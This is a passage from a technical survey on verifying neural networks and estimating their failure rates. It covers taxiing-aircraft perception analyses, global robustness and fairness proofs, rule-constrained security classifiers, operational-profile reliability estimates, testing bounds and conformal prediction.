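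The table divides positions into five zones and headings into straight, left and right. The network recognised a left heading in 95.7% of cases and a straight one in 67.5%. For a right heading, it was correct in only 51.6% of cases and reported a left heading in 10.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these rates with simple models of the steering and the aircraft's motion to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A standard program then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

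The listed probabilities allow a short calculation by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead has a 26.6% chance of an unnecessary right turn, mostly because the network takes it to be pointing left. It then has a 19.9% chance of continuing straight when it should turn back, and after that a 17.2% chance of doing so again, which takes it off the taxiway. This path has a probability of

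$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 \approx 0.0091.$$

The corresponding path on the left adds very little, so the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.9%. The model is too coarse to forecast how often a real aircraft would do this, since three wrong decisions can take the modelled aircraft from the centre line off the edge.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects an image when certain units in the network have values associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The check accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network estimated the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. With the check, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.4%.

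Because the error rates come from a finite sample, Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. The calculation was too slow to go beyond their four-step setting within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data, although an error absent from a few hundred images can still happen. In the one case they could compute both ways, including these errors made little difference.

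The whole analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from a distribution that stays the same in use, but changes in lighting break this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives excerpts from separate tables for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centre line pointing straight ahead, 964 of 1,056 estimates are correct in the bright excerpt, compared with 499 of 1,147 in the dark one. In the dark excerpt, 621 of the wrong estimates give the same wrong heading. This error occurs in about 4% of estimates in bright conditions and 54% in dark ones.

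Conditions also persist from one image to the next, so errors come in runs. Suppose that half of all journeys take place in the dark and that these two rates apply at every step. The average error rate is then 29%. Treating the steps as independent gives a 2.5% chance of three such errors in a row, but the true chance is 7.9%, nearly all of it from journeys in the dark. Repeated images may fail the check together for the same reason. Katz and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it allows any combination of latent values at every step, though its set of images may leave out some real ones.

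### Closed-loop results of 2025 and 2026

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) try to make the generated images more faithful and easier to verify. (This is a different team from the one that studied activation patterns.) They argue that latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values are realistic, and a cautiously chosen range includes many images that the camera would never take. Their generator therefore has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate on the pixels that influence the controller, and to lead the controller to the same action as the real image.

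On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, this gave tighter results than a GAN. Geng and colleagues also changed how the verifier splits undecided cells. It now splits cells that contain both safe and unsafe starting states along the estimated boundary between the two, and splits the others along the dimension that most affects the controller's actions. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, this reduced the undecided share of starting states from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same computing budget. The tradeoff is that the proof covers only one image per state, so it does not cover changes in light or weather.

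In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latent variables but gave each one a physical meaning, such as the lighting. A range of latent values then corresponds to a stated range of conditions. The conditions stay fixed throughout each journey during training, but the proof allows them to change at every step, so it also covers flickering light. On the taxiing task, their smallest model reproduced unseen simulator images slightly better than the generators of Katz and colleagues. It has 50,000 parameters, while the generator used in the 2021 proof has 232,000. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with this smaller model.

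Their proofs concern a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells.

| Generated images | Verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | Earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
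| Colour, from the new model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

For most of the new proofs, the verifier computed forwards from the starting states for part of the flight, then worked backwards from the collision to show that the two sets of states do not overlap. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the verifier had not yet analysed.

About 35% of cells fail, mostly because the car physically cannot stop in time. With the braking constants given in the paper, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. Over the whole range of starting states, even immediate full braking comes too late in about 32% of cases. The controller can therefore be at fault in only a few per cent of the cells, and an operational profile would probably give little weight to starts from which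 no driver could stop.

The complete result in the second row also relies on the less faithful images. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the GAN's grey images scored 0.449 against unseen simulator images, compared with 0.713 for the new grey model and 0.823 for the colour model. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects any of these models to the camera they replace, and all the images come from a simulator.

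For the colour result, they also had to replace the controller's attention network, which estimates distances and is hard to bound, with a convolutional network. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each design, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

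## Proving robustness over the whole input space

The proofs about aircraft controllers cover whole ranges of positions and speeds, while a certificate for an image covers only a single ball around that image, so every new image needs its own certificate. A proof covering all possible inputs would only need to be done once, and it would still hold if the kind of inputs changed. But nobody can prove plain local robustness for every input, because any useful classifier violates it somewhere. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker or different properties that a useful classifier can satisfy everywhere.

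### The boundary between classes

Suppose a classifier is locally robust with radius $\varepsilon$ at every input. Any two inputs can be joined by a straight line divided into steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. Local robustness guarantees that both ends of each step get the same class, so the two inputs do too. The classifier must therefore assign the same class to every input. This holds for any positive radius, because a smaller radius only adds more steps.

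The argument needs a continuous path between the inputs. Some inputs are categorical, such as a loan applicant's gender, so a classifier can change its answer between categories without violating robustness. Wurm constructs another exception, in which two classes tie across a whole strip and either one counts as the prediction there. He considers such functions very artificial and unlikely to result from ordinary training.

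### An output for "no answer"

Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain. They add an output $\bot$, meaning "no answer", and call a classifier $\varepsilon$-globally-robust if

$$\forall x_1, x_2: \quad \|x_1 - x_2\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2) \ \text{ or } \ F(x_1) = \bot \ \text{ or } \ F(x_2) = \bot.$$

Regions with different classes can then no longer touch. A strip at least $\varepsilon$ wide must separate them, and the classifier abstains inside it.

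To decide when to abstain, the network needs a limit on how steeply its scores can change. Let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score $f_i$, meaning that the score never changes by more than $K_i$ times the distance the input moves. If class $j$ has the highest score at $x$, the extra output has the score

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j} \big\{ f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\varepsilon \big\}.$$

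When the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the top class's score can fall by at most $K_j\varepsilon$ and another class's score can rise by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. If the top score exceeds $y_\bot$, no other score can overtake it. For example, if two classes score 5 and 3 and $K_i = K_j = 2$, then $y_\bot = 3 + 4\varepsilon$, so the network predicts the top class when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 and abstains otherwise.

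Here $F$ is the original network and $\bar F^{\varepsilon}$ is the network with the extra output. Leino and colleagues prove that if $\bar F^{\varepsilon}(x) \ne \bot$, then $\bar F^{\varepsilon}(x) = F(x)$ and $F$ is $\varepsilon$-locally-robust at $x$. They also prove that $\bar F^{\varepsilon/2}$ is $\varepsilon$-globally-robust. The second theorem follows from the first and their earlier result that robust inputs with different classes lie more than twice the radius apart.

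Each bound is the product of the largest factors by which the network's layers can stretch a difference between inputs. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the bound was above ten million, and none of its correct predictions was certified. Training with $\bot$ as an answer that is always wrong lowered the bound to 15.8. The bound is fixed once training ends, so certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomised smoothing.

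A single bound for the whole input space need not certify fewer points than separate local bounds, even though one steep area anywhere raises it for every input. Leino and colleagues show that for any finite set of points that a two-class network can certify with local bounds, there is a classifier that makes the same predictions and certifies them all with one global bound. Its score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. They prove only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

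Because of the global guarantee, the networks built by Leino and colleagues abstain on some real images. The accuracies they report imply the following ranges for how often this happens.

| Test set | Radius | Correct before abstaining (%) | Correct and answered (%) | Abstains on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 34.2 to 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 18.6 to 41.6 |
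| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 13.1 to 77.6 |

The network abstains on every image it would have classified correctly but cannot certify, and on an unknown share of the images it would have misclassified. On CIFAR-10, it withholds correct predictions for 18.6% of images. An attack could overturn 7.8 percentage points of these, and the other 10.8 may be robust predictions that the bound was too loose to certify.

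These percentages describe typical performance on images like those in the test sets. The theorems also hold for photographs taken in fog, but a network could satisfy the definition by abstaining on all of them, or even on every input. The network can also give wrong answers, which could happen for up to 23% of CIFAR-10 test images.

### The confidence needed to rule out a flip

A developer can leave a classifier unchanged and ask how confident it must be for its prediction to be safe. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the margin between the predicted class's score and the next highest score. A classifier is $\delta$-globally robust for a class if no permitted change can alter its prediction for any input that it assigns to that class with a margin of at least $\delta$. Inputs near a decision boundary have small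 margins, so they don't count as violations.

Their program, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest $\delta$ with this property. It turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any input that a permitted change can flip gives a lower bound on $\delta$, because $\delta$ must be above that input's margin. If the solver proves that no input with a margin above some value can be flipped, that value is an upper bound. VHAGaR runs attacks early to find flippable inputs with large margins, which lets the solver skip much of the search.

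In one test on an MNIST network, the permitted change was to blacken a 3 × 3 square at the centre of the image. Within three hours, VHAGaR found the exact margin above which this change can never turn a 2 into a 3. Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, still had a gap of 86.6 between its lower and upper bounds on this margin. Across all the experiments, which also covered changes such as shifts in brightness and position, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. The margins are differences between raw scores, so the gaps are meaningful only for comparing the two verifiers.

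The threshold must hold for every possible image, including what Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call "meaningless noise". A pattern of static that the network confidently labels a 2 can therefore set the threshold for real handwriting. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from searching images in a dataset. Sampling can miss rare real images that are easy to flip, but part of this difference probably comes from inputs that no camera would produce. If so, a user who applied the global threshold would reject many real images that no permitted change could flip. Restricting the proof to realistic images would require a mathematical description of them, which the generative models used for runway images only approximate.

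### Fairness with a confidence threshold

Users often see confidence as a percentage instead of a margin. Many networks produce it with the softmax function, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the largest of these numbers, $\mathrm{conf}(x)$, in a single definition for robustness and fairness:

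$$\forall x, x': \quad \mathrm{cond}(x, x') \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

For robustness, the condition is that the two inputs are close in every feature. For fairness, it is that they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, and are close in every other feature. This is individual fairness, which compares one person with a hypothetical near-copy rather than comparing the average treatment of two groups.

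The verifier they built on, Marabou, handles piecewise-linear functions, so they replaced softmax with an approximation made of 35 linear segments. Their soundness proof allows for the approximation error. With their settings, this allowance is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten, on a scale that ends at 1, so the method suits tasks with few classes.

Athavale and colleagues tested it on four networks of up to 50 units, trained on records about people. The German Credit network, which classifies credit risk with 71% accuracy, was robust above a confidence of 0.75, but the verifier found counterexamples below 0.7. The networks for the other three datasets were robust at all confidences above 0.5, and each query took less than a minute.

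Those passes are less impressive than they look, because confidence with two classes is always at least 0.5, so this threshold excludes almost nothing. The argument about small steps applies again. When only continuous features vary, a network that passes can change its answer only across a strip as wide as the permitted change, where its confidence stays within about 0.01 of 0.5. Its answers can still depend on categorical features. The network for the Adult dataset, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, had an accuracy of 77%. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn less, so answering "no" for everyone would be nearly as accurate. The network may have been easy to prove robust because it seldom changes its answer.

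The fairness results varied more. The German Credit network was fair with respect to gender and age above a confidence of 0.5. Another network was trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend. Even with a confidence threshold of 0.99, the verifier found pairs of inputs that differed in ethnicity and got different predictions. At 0.999, it took nearly three hours to prove that no such pair exists.

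The COMPAS proof covers only defendants for whom the network is more than 99.9% confident, so its value depends on how many real defendants meet that threshold. The proof also doesn't rule out that the network relies on other features correlated with ethnicity, because changing only the ethnicity entry would not reveal this.

### Two copies of the network

All these properties compare the network's outputs on two inputs. A verifier can check them with two copies of the network, as Reluplex did, but this squares the number of possible patterns of active and inactive units.

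The global problem is no harder than the local one in terms of complexity class. Wurm proves that checking a limit on score changes for all pairs of nearby inputs is coNP-complete for ReLU networks when distance is the largest change to any input coordinate, and the same holds for local robustness. To show that the global problem is in coNP, he combines two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair, into a larger network that outputs zero exactly when the scores differ by no more than the limit. The problem then becomes checking whether the larger network outputs zero everywhere.

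Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, check the same kind of limit, but only for pairs of inputs inside a box, which sets a range for each input value. If two inputs in the box differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every value, a chosen output may differ by at most $\delta$. If this holds for every class score, any input whose highest score leads by more than $2\delta$ keeps its class under such a change. This threshold is often higher than necessary because it allows for the highest score falling by $\delta$ while another rises by $\delta$.

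Bounding each copy separately would ignore how close the two inputs are. Over a large box, a unit might range from 0 to 10 in each copy, so separate bounds allow a difference of 10 even if nearby inputs never make it differ by more than 0.1. Fukuda and colleagues therefore also track the difference between each unit's values in the two copies, which they call a relational neuron. At the input, every difference lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Weighted sums are simple because the weights apply directly to the differences and the constant terms cancel.

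The ReLUs cause the loss of precision. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference before a ReLU and $\Delta y$ the difference after it. If the unit is inactive in both copies, $\Delta y$ is 0, and if it is active in both, $\Delta y$ equals $\Delta x$. In general, $\Delta y$ lies between 0 and $\Delta x$. The verifier encloses these possibilities between two straight lines. If $\Delta x$ can range from −1 to 1, then at $\Delta x = 0$ the lines allow any $\Delta y$ from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true value is exactly 0.

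Their verifier, SABRE, removes this error by splitting on the sign of $\Delta x$. When $\Delta x$ is positive, it can use the exact limits $0 \le \Delta y \le \Delta x$, and when $\Delta x$ is negative, it can use $\Delta x \le \Delta y \le 0$. It chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound on the final output. SABRE is incomplete because $\Delta y$ can still lie anywhere between the two limits after a split, whereas splitting an ordinary ReLU makes its output an exact linear function of its input.

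Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. They first ran RaVeN, an earlier method that tracks differences without splitting, and then tried to solve the remaining problems by splitting either relational neurons or ordinary units.

| Network | Units | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting ordinary units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
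| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than splitting ordinary units, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. When they could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel value, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and ordinary splitting solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and ordinary splitting solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's weaker results to the network's many ReLUs that can be either active or inactive, because of which each relational split helps only a little when the differences are already small.

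The image results cover only small regions of the input space, although they are called global. The box for each image problem surrounds one seed image and lets each pixel value move by between 2/256 and 12/256. A proof covers all pairs of inputs inside that box, which is about the size of the region covered by an ordinary local robustness proof. Only the ACAS Xu boxes come from the system's intended operating ranges, and those networks are the smallest in the table.

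Leino and colleagues obtained guarantees for the whole input space on much larger networks, including one for Tiny-ImageNet with eight convolutional layers, because they trained each network to have a small steepness bound that takes little computation. Verifying a network trained without the property in mind requires a search, which has so far succeeded only for small networks or small regions.

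### Rules for security classifiers

A classifier can satisfy some global properties without abstaining or setting a threshold, because those properties are compatible with a decision boundary. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) defined such properties for detecting spam accounts and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. They wanted global properties because attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test set, so the share of test inputs with local certificates may be a poor guide to robustness on the inputs in use.

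Let $\mathcal{F}(x)$ be a suspicion score, with anything at or above 0 classified as malicious. Monotonicity in a feature $j$ means that raising this feature and leaving the others alone never lowers the score:

$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and } \ x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{F}(x) \le \mathcal{F}(x').$$

For example, a website that uses more background processes should never look less suspicious, because secret mining usually needs many of them. A Twitter account's score should never rise with its number of followers, because followers cost a spammer money. The guarantee makes evasion through these features expensive but does not rule it out.

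Stability limits how far the score can move when a feature takes any other value at all:

$$x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i \ne j \;\Rightarrow\; |\mathcal{F}(x) - \mathcal{F}(x')| \le c.$$

An account that scores at least $c$ then remains flagged whatever the attacker does to that feature. A third property applies to features that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as the name of a function in a website's code. If the classifier is, say, 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing only these features must not make the classifier label the input benign. These features can still affect decisions the classifier is less sure about, where they improve accuracy.

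Chen and colleagues used sets of if-then rules because such rules are easier to verify than neural networks. They trained a classifier, used a verifier to search for a pair of inputs that broke a property, added a constraint forbidding that violation, and retrained, repeating the process until the verifier found no more violations. In their worked example, a website with one background process scored higher than an otherwise identical one with three. One round of retraining corrected this, and the verifier then proved the property for all inputs.

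Their classifier for Twitter spam accounts satisfied five properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of a standard model that satisfied none of the properties. These differences were measured on test data and could change as spammers adapt, but the five properties would still hold.

Monotonicity rules partly specify which answers are correct, while robustness does not. A network trained with two labels swapped can still be perfectly robust, but a spam detector trained with its labels swapped would tend to break the rule by treating accounts with many followers as more suspicious. Even so, a detector that clears every account satisfies all three properties described here. The rules also have to be true, which people can judge for followers and background processes because these features have a plain meaning, unlike the brightness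 of a single pixel.

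## Estimating how often a system fails in use

A monotonicity proof covers every account that a spam detector could receive, but it does not show how many accounts the detector will misjudge next month, because that depends on which accounts turn up. Engineers who assess conventional software have long estimated failure rates from the operational profile, the mix of situations the software meets in use. Researchers have been adapting this approach to neural networks since at least 2019.

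### Failure rates weighted by use

The calculation divides the possible inputs into regions. Write $\mathrm{Op}_i$ for the probability that the next input falls in region $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the probability that the system fails on an input from that region. The overall failure probability is

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that for a classifier this equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

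Suppose a system fails with probability $10^{-4}$ in common conditions, which make up 99% of use, and with probability 0.2 in rare ones, which make up the other 1%. Then

$$\lambda = 0.99 \times 10^{-4} + 0.01 \times 0.2 \approx 0.0021.$$

About 95% of the failures happen in the rare conditions, so eliminating every failure in common conditions would lower the failure rate by only 5%. If the rare conditions grow to 5% of use, the failure rate rises to about 0.010, although the network is unchanged, and the chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without a failure drops from 12% to about 1 in 25,000.

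Systems differ in how sensitive their failure rates are to the mix of questions they receive. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o answered about 91% of one set and 55% of the other correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84%. If the harder set grows from 10% to 90% of the questions, GPT-4o's failure rate rises from 13% to 41% and Sonnet's from 11% to 15%. These mixes are illustrative and were not measured from real users' questions.

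The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to its failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A verifier's counterexample is also a fault, and how often it would cause a failure is unknown, as with the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

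The profile is uncertain too. If 2 of 200 logged inputs came from the rare conditions, a 95% confidence interval for their share of use runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In the example above, the failure rate could then be from 0.0003 to 0.0072, even if the rates within each condition were known exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore treats the profile as uncertain when it estimates the reliability of several language models working together.

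Testers can sample the rare conditions more heavily and correct for this with the weights. In the example, 1,000 tests drawn from the profile would include only about ten rare cases. Splitting the tests equally between the two conditions would cut the standard error of the estimated rate to about a third. It would also give a separate failure rate for each condition, so testers could recalculate the overall rate when the profile changes.

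### From local robustness to a failure rate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, used local robustness to estimate the failure rate of each region, or cell, of the input space. They made the cells so small that all inputs in one should have the same correct label. To choose the size, they measured the distance between the closest data points with different labels.

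Their main example classifies points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the observed points into a continuous density. If the labelled points in a cell all have the same label, the cell takes that label, and they sample random points from the cell to estimate how often the network disagrees with it. If the points have different labels, they assume that the network always fails in that cell. If a cell contains no labelled points, they treat the network's most frequent prediction there as the correct label.

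Dividing the space of images in this way would create far too many cells. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead samples balls around known images. It estimates how often inputs fall in each ball from a compressed description of the ball's image, and estimates the ball's failure rate by making random changes to that image. The results from both papers are as follows.

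| Paper | Data | Training | Test error (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Points, main example | Ordinary | 1.80 | 0.49 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Points, sparse data | Ordinary | 8.00 | 0.83 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Points, dense data | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues | MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35 | 3.65 |
| Dong and colleagues | MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35 | 0.047 |
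| Dong and colleagues | MNIST | Against attacks | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54 | 31.52 |
| Dong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Against attacks | 16.28 | 9.68 |

The low estimates for the points are hard to accept. Both papers assume that the data represent the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and needs no assumptions about cells. For the sparse data, the test error is almost ten times the new estimate. One likely cause of the low estimates is the labelling of empty cells, since an empty cell where the network is always wrong counts as having no failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling relies on a strong assumption.

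The confidence bounds don't account for this error. For the main example, the stated 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound matches the paper's formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

For MNIST, the two papers' estimates differ by a factor of 77, although the networks have identical training and test errors. The papers sample and weight the images differently, and the later procedure seems to count frequency twice. It draws images from a dataset that is supposed to represent the operational profile, then weights each image by how common similar images are. Suppose two equally large regions receive 90% and 10% of inputs. Sampling already splits the images 9 to 1, and weighting changes the ratio to 81 to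 1, so the rarer region counts for 1.2% instead of 10%. If unusual digits are harder to classify, this makes the estimate too low.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network has about half the test error of the attack-trained one but more than three times its estimated failure rate, because random changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel often make it misclassify images. This ranking matters in use only if cameras produce such changes. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a ball are equally likely, but note that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different distribution.

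Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, and to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Attack training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate, but it cut the robot's average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.99 to 0.80 on the test images. They warn that such a large drop can make the system less reliable overall. In a further test on a medical decision tree with 11 inputs, the method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 random samples. This is better evidence for the method than the image results, but the task is much simpler.

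A proof can replace sampling within a cell. If a verifier proves that the network is correct on a share $v_i$ of the inputs in a cell, then $\lambda_i \le 1 - v_i$. (Zhao and colleagues suggest using the proved share itself as the failure rate, which must be a mistake.) When there are too many cells to check, an assessor can check only the most common ones and assume failure in the rest. If the checked cells cover 99% of use, the remaining 1% adds 0.01 to the bound, which is far too much for most safety-critical systems.

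For language models, a cell becomes a set of ways to make the same request. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testing only one version of each request would miss this variation. To estimate a failure rate, an assessor would also need to know how often users choose each wording or format.

### The limit of failure-free testing

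The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the system on inputs drawn from its operational profile. Suppose it completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any $p$ that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

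This is enough for modest claims. For example, Zhao proposes accepting a customer-support system only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. That takes 119 such conversations with no serious failures, or 188 with one.

The same calculation shows that testing alone cannot establish that a system is extremely reliable. Civil aviation commonly uses a target of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for catastrophic failures of large aircraft. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or 342 years of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Simulation is faster, but even if none of the 1.5 million encounters in the earlier ACAS Xu work had ended in a collision, they would have supported a bound of only $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per encounter.

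The $3/n$ bound also assumes independent trials and a perfect judge of failure. If 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and the turns in each conversation tend to succeed or fail together, there may be only about 100 independent trials. The bound is then 3% instead of 0.15%. If the judge misses half the failures, the bound doubles.

A system that passes its tests can also become less reliable when its use changes. The system in the first example has a 12% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, which would support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.3%. That claim would be true at first, but false once the rare conditions reached 5% of use. Zhao recommends stating in advance which changes require a new assessment. For a language-model service, these include changes in the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves or its users.

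Evidence other than test results can support stronger claims. For conventional safety-critical software, assessors sometimes argue that a program may be perfect, meaning that it has no relevant faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument can work for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find.

A proof over a large region can support part of such an argument. Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller obeys a safety rule throughout a certain region, and three million independently recorded inputs from normal use all fall inside it. By the $3/n$ calculation, at most about one input in a million falls outside. The controller therefore breaks the rule on at most about one input in a million, even if it fails on every input outside the region. A program can check whether each input lies in the region, so nobody has to judge the three million outputs. But the recorded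 inputs must represent future use, and someone must be able to state the rule, which is seldom possible for images.

### Quantitative verification

When a verifier cannot prove a property on a whole region, users may still want to know how much of the region violates it. Quantitative verification bounds the share of inputs that meet the property. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe does not measure this share, since one violating input counts the same as a million.

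Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, describes a method that works backwards from the output. The inputs that lead to an acceptable output are called its preimage. The method approximates this set with simple shapes bounded by flat surfaces, whose volumes it can add up. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

with the property $f(x) \ge 0$. The property holds when $x \le 0.5$, which is 75% of the interval.

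A verifier can reach this answer through straight-line bounds. On this interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is at most $x + 1$ and at least $2x$, so

$$-x \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; 1 - 2x.$$

The lower bound shows that the property holds for $x \le 0$, and the upper bound shows that it fails for $x > 0.5$, so the share that meets the property is between 50% and 75%. Splitting the interval at zero, where the ReLU changes state, makes both bounds exact, and the method returns 75%. With many undecided ReLUs, the exact calculation can require exponentially many pieces, but the method can stop early and still return a valid lower bound on the share.

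Kwiatkowska reports results for MNIST images where an attacker may change every pixel or cover part of the image with a patch. For a patch, the result is the share of possible patch contents that leave the classification correct. Comparing this share across positions can show where the image is most vulnerable, even if every position has at least one successful attack.

That share can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. In the example, 25% of the interval violates the property, but if 99.9% of real inputs are below zero, at most 0.1% of real inputs cause failures. Volume is an even worse guide for whole images, because most possible images are random noise. A verifier can instead add up the probability of each piece, as in the branch-and-bound work on probabilistic verification mentioned at the start. This proves limits on the failure rate under the chosen distribution, but an operator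 still has to justify that distribution.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a range to each new prediction. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. A developer collects $n$ cases that played no part in training and measures the errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$. To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of future positions, the developer sorts the errors and takes the one in place

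$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the radius $q$ of a circle around each new prediction.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the $n$ old cases and the new one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n + 1$ errors (ties only help), so

$$\Pr\big[e_{n+1} \le q\big] \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha.$$

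With 99 past cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the radius is the 90th smallest error, and the circle contains the pedestrian with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one will produce large circles. Very high reliability again requires a lot of data. A finite radius requires at least 999 cases for $\alpha = 10^{-3}$ and nearly a billion for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$.

The 90% is an average over all conditions. If common cases make up 99% of use, and the circles contain the pedestrian in 91% of them but in none of the rare cases, the overall rate is still slightly above 90%. A developer can calibrate separately for each condition, but needs enough cases from each and a way to recognise the condition during use.

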